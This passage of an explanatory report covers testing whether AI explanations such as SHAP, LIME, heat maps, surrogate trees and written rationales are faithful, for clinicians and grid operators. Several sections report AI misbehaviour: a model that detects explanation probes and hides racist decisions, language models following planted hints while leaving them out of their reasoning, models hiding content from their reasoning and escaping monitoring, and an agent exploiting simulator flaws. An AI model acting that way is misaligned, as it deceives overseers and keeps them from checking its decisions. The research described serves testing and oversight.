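2. Copy the case and change only that input, keeping to values that could occur in practice.
3. Run the model on every copy and compare the outputs.
4. Do the same for inputs that the explanation left out or ranked low.

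Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of each case, with the chosen input spread evenly across a range around its real value. The range extended above and below that value by a tenth of the difference between the input's highest and lowest values in the data. They compared the average output for the higher values with the average for the lower ones to test whether raising the input raises the output. They judged whether the output was sensitive to the input at all by measuring how much the output varied and comparing this with the variation in 100 other cases.

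An engineer can test a heat map by blurring the highlighted region and then, separately, an unhighlighted region of the same size. If blurring the unhighlighted region changes the model's output more, the map is highlighting the wrong region.

TREWS uses a version of this test to choose which values to star. The stars are therefore true of the model in one narrow sense, since they show which value would lower the score the most if it were replaced by the average. But the replacement may create an implausible patient, with an average lactate and every other sign of severe shock. The model may have learned nothing about such patients, so its output for them may reveal little about how it scores real ones. Comparing real patients who differ mainly in lactate avoids this problem, if the hospital has enough of them.

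### The same score from opposite models

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and every other complete and linear method can fail on the questions people most often use them to answer. To see why, suppose three models estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from lactate alone, and the patient's lactate is 2.0.

| | Risk at lactate 1.5 | Risk at 2.0 | Risk at 2.5 | Average risk for past patients | Score for lactate |
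|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 30% | 35% | 45% | −15 points |
| Model B | 35% | 30% | 25% | 45% | −15 points |
| Model C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% | −15 points |

With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average, which is −15 points for all three models. Yet a small rise in lactate would raise the predicted risk in model A, lower it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. The score depends on the risks each model predicts for past patients, many of whom may be very different from this one.

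The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any score and any pattern of behavior near the patient, a reasonably flexible model exists that has both. Anyone who judges a model's sensitivity from the score alone therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. In the worst case, a rule that correctly flags 80% of the models that respond to an input will wrongly flag at least 80% of those that don't.

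Real models are not worst cases, and most attribution methods give the right answer on a simple linear model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks they trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, were still close to guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

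SHAP scores can still correctly describe how an output differs from the average, but they are misleading when read as a guide to what would happen if an input changed. Operators at the copper mine and paper mill made a related mistake when they took important sensors to be causes of changes in the process. The theorem shows that the scores may not even indicate what would change the *model's output*. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question the user has and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If a display should tell a nurse whether another rise in lactate would set off the alarm, running the model a few more times would be more reliable than showing a SHAP chart.

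### Heat maps that stay the same when the model changes

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for heat maps, also called saliency maps. In the weight test, an engineer draws heat maps for a set of images, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back toward the input. After each layer, the engineer redraws the maps and measures how similar they are to the originals. The network gradually loses everything it has learned, so a map that depends on what it learned should change.

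Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A map that outlines the heart on an X-ray could therefore look like a sensible explanation of a heart failure diagnosis even if it came from a network of random numbers. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test.

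When the researchers randomized several blocks of a network trained to recognize objects, people could still make out the shape of a bird in the Integrated Gradients map. But areas that had counted for the classification might now count against it, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. A display that shows only how strongly each area counts, and not whether it counts for or against, would hide this change. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can be misleading, so the engineer needs a numerical comparison.

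In the other test, engineers shuffle the labels in the training data, train a second network until it has memorized them, and compare its heat maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. With medical scans, the second network would have learned a random diagnosis for each patient. If both networks' heat maps look the same, the maps can't be showing how the scan relates to the disease. The experiments used ordinary images such as handwritten digits, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image for the network trained on shuffled labels.

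These results are from 2018, and the tests have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. The researchers created pictures containing two objects and trained one model to identify the first and another to identify the second, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed the weight test on these tasks.

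A hospital could ask a supplier for a similar test on medical images. The supplier would add a small marker to some X-rays, train a copy of the model to rely on it, and check that the heat map highlights the marker. The hospital should also ask exactly which heat-map method was used, since Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM got opposite results when tested in 2018. A heat map can pass and still not help its users, as happened when clinicians were shown maps of a biased model's reliance on bone density.

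### A surrogate that misrepresents its model

Some explanations describe a surrogate and not the model itself. LIME, another common attribution method, creates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula's weights become the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as choosing the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

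Σ [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² *π*(*x′*) + Ω(*g*)

Here *x′* is an altered copy, *π* gives more weight to copies close to the original case, and Ω penalizes complicated formulas. A common version of SHAP fits a formula the same way but chooses *π* and Ω differently.

The test is to compare *f* and *g* on cases not used to fit *g*. If the surrogate's output often differs from the model's, the surrogate's weights do not describe the model. The choice of cases matters because *f* and *g* may agree on the artificial copies but differ on real patients.

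Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit that difference. Changing inputs at random tends to create unrealistic profiles, which a second program can learn to recognize. The researchers built a model that used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and combined it with a harmless model that used an irrelevant input. The combined system used race when a case looked real and switched to the harmless model when the case looked like one of LIME's or SHAP's altered copies. Its explanations could therefore look innocuous while its decisions about real defendants remained racist.

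*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against this attack. Even without deliberate deception, a model can behave differently on unrealistic inputs because its training data contained none. An explanation based on those inputs then describes behavior that no operator will encounter. Whoever approves the system at a hospital or grid company should therefore test it on real cases as well as altered ones, and should be able to run the model directly instead of relying on the supplier's explanations.

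### A decision tree that explains a grid controller

A surrogate can match a model's actions and still give the wrong reasons for them, as a study of power grid control shows. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network by trial and error to control a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chose among 219 actions, most of which move equipment from one busbar to another. They then trained a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the network in states where some line was above 85% of its limit. Training a simple model to copy a complex one is called distillation.

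The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. With 100 end points, it is small enough for an engineer to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds mainly propose running the tree as the controller, so that the conditions it checks would be the real reasons for each action. A supplier could instead leave the neural network in control and show operators the tree as its explanation.

In 21.7% of the test states, the tree's explanation would be for an action that the network had not chosen. The network's choice was almost always among the tree's top three, but that helps little when an operator sees reasons for only one action. The supplier could run both models and hide the explanation whenever they disagree. This would prevent operators from seeing an explanation for a different action, but it would often leave them with no explanation.

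Agreement of 78.3% may also be less impressive than it sounds. One end point of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, a rearrangement of substation 8. A rule that recommended that action regardless of the state of the grid might match the network nearly as often. Reports of how well a surrogate agrees with its model should also include the score of such a rule.

When the tree and the network choose the same action, they probably do so for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among grid states and checking how much this affected each model. The network relied mainly on line loading, and its most important input was the load on line 11. The tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, and its most important input was which busbar a piece of equipment called element 8 was on.

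An operator might therefore read that the system recommends rearranging substation 8 because element 8 is on a certain busbar, when the recommendation actually depends on line 11. The statement about element 8 would be true, and the operator could check it on the substation drawing. But if the load on line 11 fell and no switch moved, the system might drop its recommendation, and the explanation would not show why. Operators who learned from such explanations would expect the system to behave consistently in situations where it doesn't, and could be taken by surprise in an emergency.

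### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs weaken the evidence about line 11 and element 8, a problem that affects most importance scores. How a grid is connected largely determines how much power each line carries, so these two kinds of input are strongly correlated. If an engineer shuffles one and leaves the other alone, the result may be physically impossible, such as one arrangement of switches with the line loadings of another. Dmitruka and Freivalds advise caution in interpreting these scores when inputs are correlated. The scores make it likely, but don't prove, that the tree gives the wrong reasons.

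A simulator allows a better test, in which every state could occur on a real grid. The engineer could leave the switches alone and raise demand until line 11 is heavily loaded, letting the simulator recalculate every flow. Then the engineer could move element 8 to the other busbar and adjust generation to keep the load on line 11 about the same. If the network's choice changes in the first case but not the second, the tree is giving the wrong reason.

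Correlation also makes rankings unstable. Suppose two meters measure the load on the same line. One model might learn to rely on the left meter and another on the right one, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put a different meter first for each model, so it could reverse when the developer retrains the system, even though nothing about the grid has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated, because equally good models can rely on different inputs.

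An explanation for operators can most easily give up completeness, by treating the two meters as tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this by proving that when one group of inputs is correlated, scores for individual inputs can't represent even some very simple models, but scores for groups of inputs can. A display could give one score to all the readings from a line, which is also closer to how operators think about the grid. But grouping wouldn't show whether the network responds to line loading or to the connections, because those two groups are correlated with each other.

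### Planting a hint in the question

A text rationale has no scores to check, so researchers test it by giving the model a known reason to choose an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention it.

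Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the test in a form that a hospital could adapt:

1. Give the model a case and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note in the chart that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia, and run the model again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
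4. Count how many of those rationales mention the hint.

A rationale fails this test if it lists a cough and a shadow on the lung but leaves out the note that changed the diagnosis. Zaman and Srivastava ran it on three fairly small language models, using general reasoning questions. For every combination of model, question set and type of hint, at least 80% of the rationales failed.

Mehta tested 11 larger models in December 2025 and found that their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't measure how often the explanations were faithful, because Mehta included trials in which the model ignored the hint. An explanation isn't unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. Mehta also reports that the models nearly always said they had noticed the hint when asked afterward. This is weak evidence of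 concealment, because the question suggested that there might have been a hint.

When the hint was that a user who was usually right believed a particular wrong answer, the models chose that answer 45.5% of the time, and their reasoning mentioned the user's belief in only 43.6% of trials. This is particularly relevant to medicine because medical records contain many opinions from colleagues. If a model repeats a referring doctor's guess and supports it with other findings, the next doctor may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

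Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. With this instruction, they also answered fewer questions correctly and followed the hints more often. A decision aid given such an instruction could include many false warnings in its rationales.

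### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is too strict. A short text can't describe everything that happened in a large network, so a rationale may leave out the hint and still be accurate about the rest. They replaced each rationale that failed the test with three dots before the model gave its answer. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. Where the answer changed, the rationale had helped to produce the original answer even though it never mentioned the hint. For example, a note suggesting pneumonia might lead the model to write mostly about the patient's cough, and that text might then lead it to answer "pneumonia".

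Zaman and Srivastava also had the models produce many rationales for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting. They conclude that a rationale's failure to mention a hint does not alone prove that it is unfaithful.

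Their argument matters to researchers who want to know what written reasoning can reveal about a model. It is less reassuring for operators, who read one rationale rather than sixteen. If the pneumonia diagnosis depended on a colleague's note that the rationale left out, a doctor needs to know that, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

Replacing the rationale is also a useful test on its own. If the answer stays the same without the written reasons, the model may not have needed them. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether the test measures faithfulness or how good the model is at the task. A model that can easily answer a question will give the same answer with or without written steps, even if the steps describe its reasoning well. The test also works only when the reasons come before the answer, which they didn't in GPT-4's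 melanoma example.

### Answers that need no written reasoning

Language models can now solve much harder problems without writing out any steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

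The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The test used direct instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models became better at solving problems without written steps as their initial training on text improved. Later training, in which models learn from rewards or from text written by other models, can give them more control over what they write in their reasoning.

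Neither study tested explanations for doctors or grid operators, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still use the steps it does write. But many decisions in a hospital or control room take a professional much less than 40 minutes. A model that can reach such a decision without writing anything could add a fluent rationale that played no part in it. A hospital that replaces its language model with a newer one should run the hint test again, because the new model may diagnose more accurately but be less likely to state what its diagnosis depended on.

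## Building explanations that are faithful from the start

Testing can expose an unfaithful explanation but can't repair it. Designers can avoid much of the problem by making decisions with a model that people can read. They can also show what a proposed action would do, without claiming to know why the AI proposed it. Researchers are also trying to read the internal workings of neural networks, so that an explanation could come from the computation itself.

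### Models that are their own explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque ones. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, an operator can't tell whether the current case is one of them.

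This argument is strongest against surrogates, which are presented as substitutes for the whole model. It is weaker against a narrow claim such as "a lower lactate would have lowered this patient's score", which an engineer can confirm by rerunning the model. But an attribution chart or text rationale usually appears to explain much more than that.

With an interpretable model, the explanation and the model are the same thing. One of Rudin's examples is a scoring table that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. It has five yes-or-no items, such as being 18 to 24 on release, and each adds or subtracts one point. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, though a person might have drawn up something similar by hand.

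A table for the hypothetical 74-year-old who is short of breath might look like this, with invented points:

| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen ankles | +2 | +2 |
| Normal temperature | +1 | +1 |
| History of smoking | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

The doctor then converts the total into a probability of heart failure:

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
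| Probability | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

As in Rudin's table, a total of *s* points means a risk of 1/(1 + *e*^(1 − *s*)). This patient's risk is 73%. Without the swollen ankles, his total would be 0 and his risk 27%. The doctor can work this out in seconds and get exactly what the model would output, which a SHAP score can't provide.

The doctor can also see which information the model doesn't use. The X-ray isn't in the table, so if it shows pneumonia, the doctor knows that the 73% doesn't reflect it. Rudin considers this a major advantage, because people often have to combine a risk score with facts that aren't in the database.

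To find a good table, the algorithm looks for the model *f* that minimizes

(share of past cases that *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of items in *f*)

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra item is worth adding only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible model this way can take an enormous amount of computing. But Rudin reports that an algorithm found the best short list of IF–THEN rules, a related kind of model, for one set of criminal records in under a minute.

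Additive models are more flexible. They replace the fixed points with a curve for each measurement, and sometimes add a surface for a pair of measurements that matter together. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* uses a model of this form:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the risk, *β*₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve or surface. Suppose the starting value is −1.0 and a patient's lactate adds 1.1, blood pressure 0.6 and age 0.3. The total is 1.0, which again means a risk of 73%. The model actually calculates the risk this way, by adding these contributions to the starting value and converting the total to a probability.

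Experts can also correct such a model. A curve might show risk dropping suddenly at the blood pressure where doctors usually start treatment, because treated patients do better. Someone who looked only at the curve might think those patients were safe without treatment. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses additive models partly because people can examine each curve and edit the model.

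However, a model can belong to an interpretable family and still be unreadable. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the surfaces in popular additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. A hospital should therefore ask to see a model's curves and surfaces before accepting that it is interpretable.

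A faithful explanation does not make a model right. A scoring table built from biased records will have a visible bias, but someone still has to notice it. The colored warnings described their formula correctly and still steered pilots toward a full airport.

### What readability costs

According to Rudin, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, at least when the data already come as meaningful measurements. She rejects many engineers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. When she helped predict failures on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

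Recent comparisons mostly show small differences between methods. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* compared models that predict mental health problems around childbirth among Aboriginal women. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compared ways of planning bridge repairs. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested their decision tree and neural network by having each run a simulated grid. The last row of the table refers to the rules for choosing an airport in an emergency.

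| Task | Measure | Readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health around childbirth | Chance of ranking a woman with the condition above one without | 82.1% (additive model) | 79.5% (random forest) |
| Bridge maintenance | Average lifetime cost; lower is better | 1,594 (tree with one question) | 1,541 (neural network) |
| Simulated grid | Three-week runs completed, out of 100 | 59 (decision tree) | 37 (neural network) |
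| Emergency airport | Accuracy | 78.3% (IF–THEN rules) | 82.2% (neural network) |

Using a simple model based on a single question about the bridge's condition raised the average cost by only about 3.5%, although costs also varied more from run to run. But planners have months to decide on repairs, so this isn't evidence about real-time control.

The grid result favors readable models even more, but the neural network was a weak baseline. Dmitruka and Freivalds had only partly trained it, and it sometimes chose at random between actions it rated about equally, while the tree always took its top choice. A random forest of 100 trees also completed 59 runs, though its more than 190,000 branching and end points made it impossible to read. So the advantage probably came from how the researchers made the copies, and making the tree readable did not hurt its performance. In one run the tree briefly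 pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and the researchers call for separate safety checks before anyone uses it on a real grid.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and long medical records. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the dataset is small. *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* notes that additive models struggle when many variables interact, as in images and electronic health records.

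A concept bottleneck model is a compromise. A neural network first estimates predefined findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in both lungs, and a simple formula then turns those findings into a diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees about the heart can correct that finding and see the diagnosis change. The doctor can't see how the network arrived at the findings, but can check them against the X-ray.

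*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that models that diagnose from a list of named findings lose accuracy when the list leaves out something important. Newer versions recover the accuracy by also using information that isn't on the list. The diagnosis may then depend on something the listed findings don't cover, so a hospital should ask which version a supplier is selling.

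Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Hospitals and grid companies could ask suppliers for that comparison without waiting for a law.

### Showing what an action would do

A designer who needs an opaque model can still avoid false explanations by leaving out the reasons and showing consequences instead. On a grid, a load-flow calculation does this. It takes the power that each place supplies or uses, together with the map of connections, and works out the flow on every line. In its simplified form, the flow between places *i* and *j* is

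flow = (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)/*x*

where *θ* describes the timing of the alternating voltage at each end and *x* is the line's reactance, its resistance to changes in current. The program finds the values of *θ* that make supply and demand balance everywhere.

In an invented grid, a power station at A supplies 900 megawatts to a city at C and 90 megawatts to a town at B. Three lines with equal reactance connect A to C, A to B, and B to C. The line from A to B is overloaded, but an AI recommends opening the line from B to C.

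| | Limit, megawatts | Now | B–C open | B–C open, then A–B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–C | 1,000 | 630 | 900 | 900 |
| Line A–B | 300 | 360 | 90 | Failed |
| Line B–C | 500 | 270 | Open | Open |
| Power in the town at B | | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the city's power had been flowing through B. Opening the second half of that route forces this power onto the direct line, which has spare capacity. The operator can confirm this in a simulator without knowing how the AI found the action.

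The last column shows why it matters which consequences an explanation includes. If A–B failed today, the town would still get power through C, and the direct line would carry 990 megawatts, just within its limit. After the switching, the same failure would black out the town. A screen that showed only the third column would be accurate but would hide this new risk.

Flight-performance calculations can serve pilots in the same way. A program uses the aircraft's weight, the wind and the state of the runway to estimate the distance needed to stop. If the estimate is 2,100 meters for a 2,400-meter runway, the crew can judge whether a 300-meter margin is enough without knowing how an AI ranked the airports. But if the runway is wetter than last reported, there may be no margin.

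Such a display makes no claim about the model, so it can't misdescribe it. But it has several gaps of its own.

A tool such as GridOptions may never show operators the best option. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to let operators enter their own actions and compare them with its recommendations. They also propose an alert when the tool recommends an action it hasn't recommended before, so that operators know to check that recommendation more carefully.

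The tool's inputs may be wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention measurement errors and weather-dependent power stations as sources of uncertainty, and say the tool still needs a way to quantify that uncertainty. A single figure of 98% looks safe, but operators might choose differently if the result ranged from 91% to 107% across plausible forecasts.

The simulator may be wrong too. For example, an ordinary load-flow calculation describes the grid only after it has settled, so it misses the first seconds after a switch opens. Simulator errors are particularly dangerous when an AI has learned by trial and error in the same simulator that operators use to check it. The AI may have learned to exploit one of the simulator's flaws, and running the simulator again would then repeat the mistake. A control room should check the AI with a separately built calculation and compare past forecasts with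 the flows that its meters later recorded.

For most treatments, medicine has no equivalent of a load-flow calculation, so charts that score alternative doses, like the AI Clinician's, show only a model's estimates.

Finally, the consequences of an AI's recommendations reveal little about when it will fail. An operator may confirm a hundred good recommendations without learning that they all depend on one sensor, because discovering that dependence requires studying the model.

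### What researchers can read inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. For each input, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, one from each neuron. These are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation that each stand for one reusable piece of information, such as "enlarged heart". A common tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

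*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *W′z* + *b′*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts *W*, *W′*, *b* and *b′* so that the rebuilt *x̂* is close to *x*. Each position in *z* is a candidate feature, which researchers usually name by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue, represents each feature by the ten small image patches that activate it most. If the ten X-rays that most activate a feature all show both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, the researcher may name the feature after the wrong one.

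A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a known concept from a network's activations, such as whether an X-ray came from a portable machine. A successful probe shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it.

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate this with two sentences. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", that activation carries the information that made the difference. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a set of parts *S* as

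effect = *M*(original output) − *M*(output with *S* replaced)

where *M* is a score such as the model's preference for the original answer. By repeating the test, researchers can assemble a circuit, meaning the parts and connections that together produce one behavior.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs from a "replacement model", in which more readable components stand in for parts of the original network. As with any surrogate, the problem is that the replacement could reach the right answer by different steps from the original.

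### How much these accounts cover

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behavior it is meant to account for. They give no source for the figure, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. The figure also applies to one chosen behavior, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, so it does not mean researchers understand most of what a network does.

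The missing share may matter most for safety. Barez and colleagues warn that components outside the circuit can handle unusual cases, which are when an operator most needs help. Attribution graphs also have gaps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls its own explanations of behavior incomplete, because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph without running the original model.

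*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features preserved up to 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks with CT and MRI scans. This suggests the features hold much of the useful information in a scan. But Barez and colleagues caution that rebuilding a network's activations is not the same as reproducing how the network uses them.

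Researchers also haven't settled what the basic unit of an explanation should be. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits built from ordinary neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Even careful explanations of very small networks have needed correction. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team published an explanation in 2023 of networks trained on a well-defined type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete, so an operator's display based on these explanations would have had to change twice for the same networks.

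### Attempts to reach clinicians

Several groups have applied these methods to medical models, but most did not involve clinicians making a decision. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) extracted features from a model of chest X-rays and judged how interpretable the features were using statistical measures and names generated by another AI. Work on models that follow a patient over time has barely begun. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes itself as the first to apply sparse autoencoders to models that track how clinical data vary over both time and space.

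In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) came closer to something a doctor might use. They built a medical search engine that turns each question and document into a short list of active features and ranks documents by how well their lists match the question's. Because the engine uses these features to rank the documents, they are part of how it chooses rather than an explanation added afterward.

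One question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The search ranked a passage with the answer only 23rd. It ranked another passage higher because that passage strongly activated the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance, even though it didn't activate the feature for infant health at all. These activations explain the mistake clearly, and an engineer could use them to improve the search. A doctor could find the same mistake by noticing that the passage doesn't mention infants.

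Bouchacourt and Brison report that one can infer a feature's meaning from the questions and documents that activate it most strongly. This doesn't show that doctors who saw the features would find better answers or treat patients differently.

Lincroft and colleagues studied 61 people with no background in AI research, who used either PatchLens, a tool for inspecting and changing a language model's activations, or an existing educational tool. PatchLens users were far more likely to try their own sentences (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29) and found the work less mentally demanding. The study was inconclusive on whether either group learned more, and none of the tasks involved a safety-critical decision.

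No published experiment appears to have tested whether features, circuits or attribution graphs help clinicians, pilots or grid operators make better decisions.

### The researcher's question and the operator's

Operators mostly want to know about the world, but Rudin notes that an "explanation" in this field describes how a model works, not how the world works.

| | Researcher | Operator |
|---|---|---|
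| Question | How does this model detect heart failure? | Should I treat this man for heart failure now? |
| Evidence | Thousands of X-rays and full access to the model | One patient, his tests and the model's output |
| Time | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours |
| Success | Predicting what the model will do | Giving the right treatment |
| A useful discovery | The model often mistakes a pacemaker for a sign of heart failure | This man has a pacemaker, so the output is unreliable |

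Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

This measure is sensible for a researcher, but a doctor needs to know when to disagree with the model. If the model is wrong about a patient, a doctor who perfectly predicts its output has predicted a wrong diagnosis. An explanation could therefore score very well on this measure without helping the doctor decide when to disagree.

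The table's last row shows that the researcher's discovery about pacemakers can still help the doctor once someone turns it into a warning about a particular patient.

### Through engineers or straight to the operator

The case for the indirect route is that engineers have the time to study a model and the power to change it. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) used a sparse autoencoder on a model that reads breast X-rays and found several confounding factors, which are influences on the output that don't indicate disease. Rudin describes an older case in which a network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. The word describes the machine, not the patient's lungs, though very sick patients are more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable machine.

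An engineer who finds such a shortcut can retrain the model, so doctors never need to look at its features. This is safer than relying on each doctor to spot the shortcut during a busy shift. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, doctors recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost, even when heat maps pointed to bone density.

Where engineers can't fix a known flaw, they could build a probe that runs alongside the decision aid and detects the pattern of activations that accompanies the failure. The screen could then hide the diagnosis and show "Unreliable for patients with a pacemaker". The doctor would learn where the tool fails, which is one of the hardest questions operators ask, and could check the X-ray for a pacemaker.

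Barez and colleagues warn that feature-based detectors can fail silently when the inputs change. For example, a detector trained without examples of a new pacemaker model may give no warning. Hospitals therefore need to test the detector on data from their own patients and make sure that staff don't read the absence of a warning as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

Others want clinicians to have more direct access to what models encode. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* objects that clinicians can't question or verify this in current image models. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) suggest that sparse autoencoders may be essential for using language models safely in medicine.

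The best argument for direct access is that it lets the doctor catch errors in the current case, which an audit of past patients can't cover. For example, if the screen shows that the feature for an enlarged heart was strongly active, but the heart on the X-ray is a normal size, the doctor can tell that something is wrong.

For this to work, the feature must mean what its label suggests and must have influenced the diagnosis. The doctor must also be able to check it in the time available. If the label is wrong or the feature had no influence, the explanation is only plausible, and it may be more persuasive because it seems to come from inside the machine. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* also describes these methods as expensive to run and difficult to communicate to clinicians.

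The case for the indirect route is stronger at present, because doctors don't have to interpret features under pressure and a shortcut found in the laboratory is worth fixing anyway. A supplier who wants to show features to clinicians should first compare them with a concept bottleneck model, which can show the same findings under names that doctors chose and lets doctors correct those findings.

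## Running a trial that can show an explanation misleading people

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still lead operators to accept bad advice. Only a trial with people can show whether it does, and many trials can't because the AI is never wrong or every participant sees the explanation. GridOptions, for example, gave no poor solutions during its evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't show whether operators would be misled into accepting one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Twenty used lay people or other novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

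### A trial for a control room

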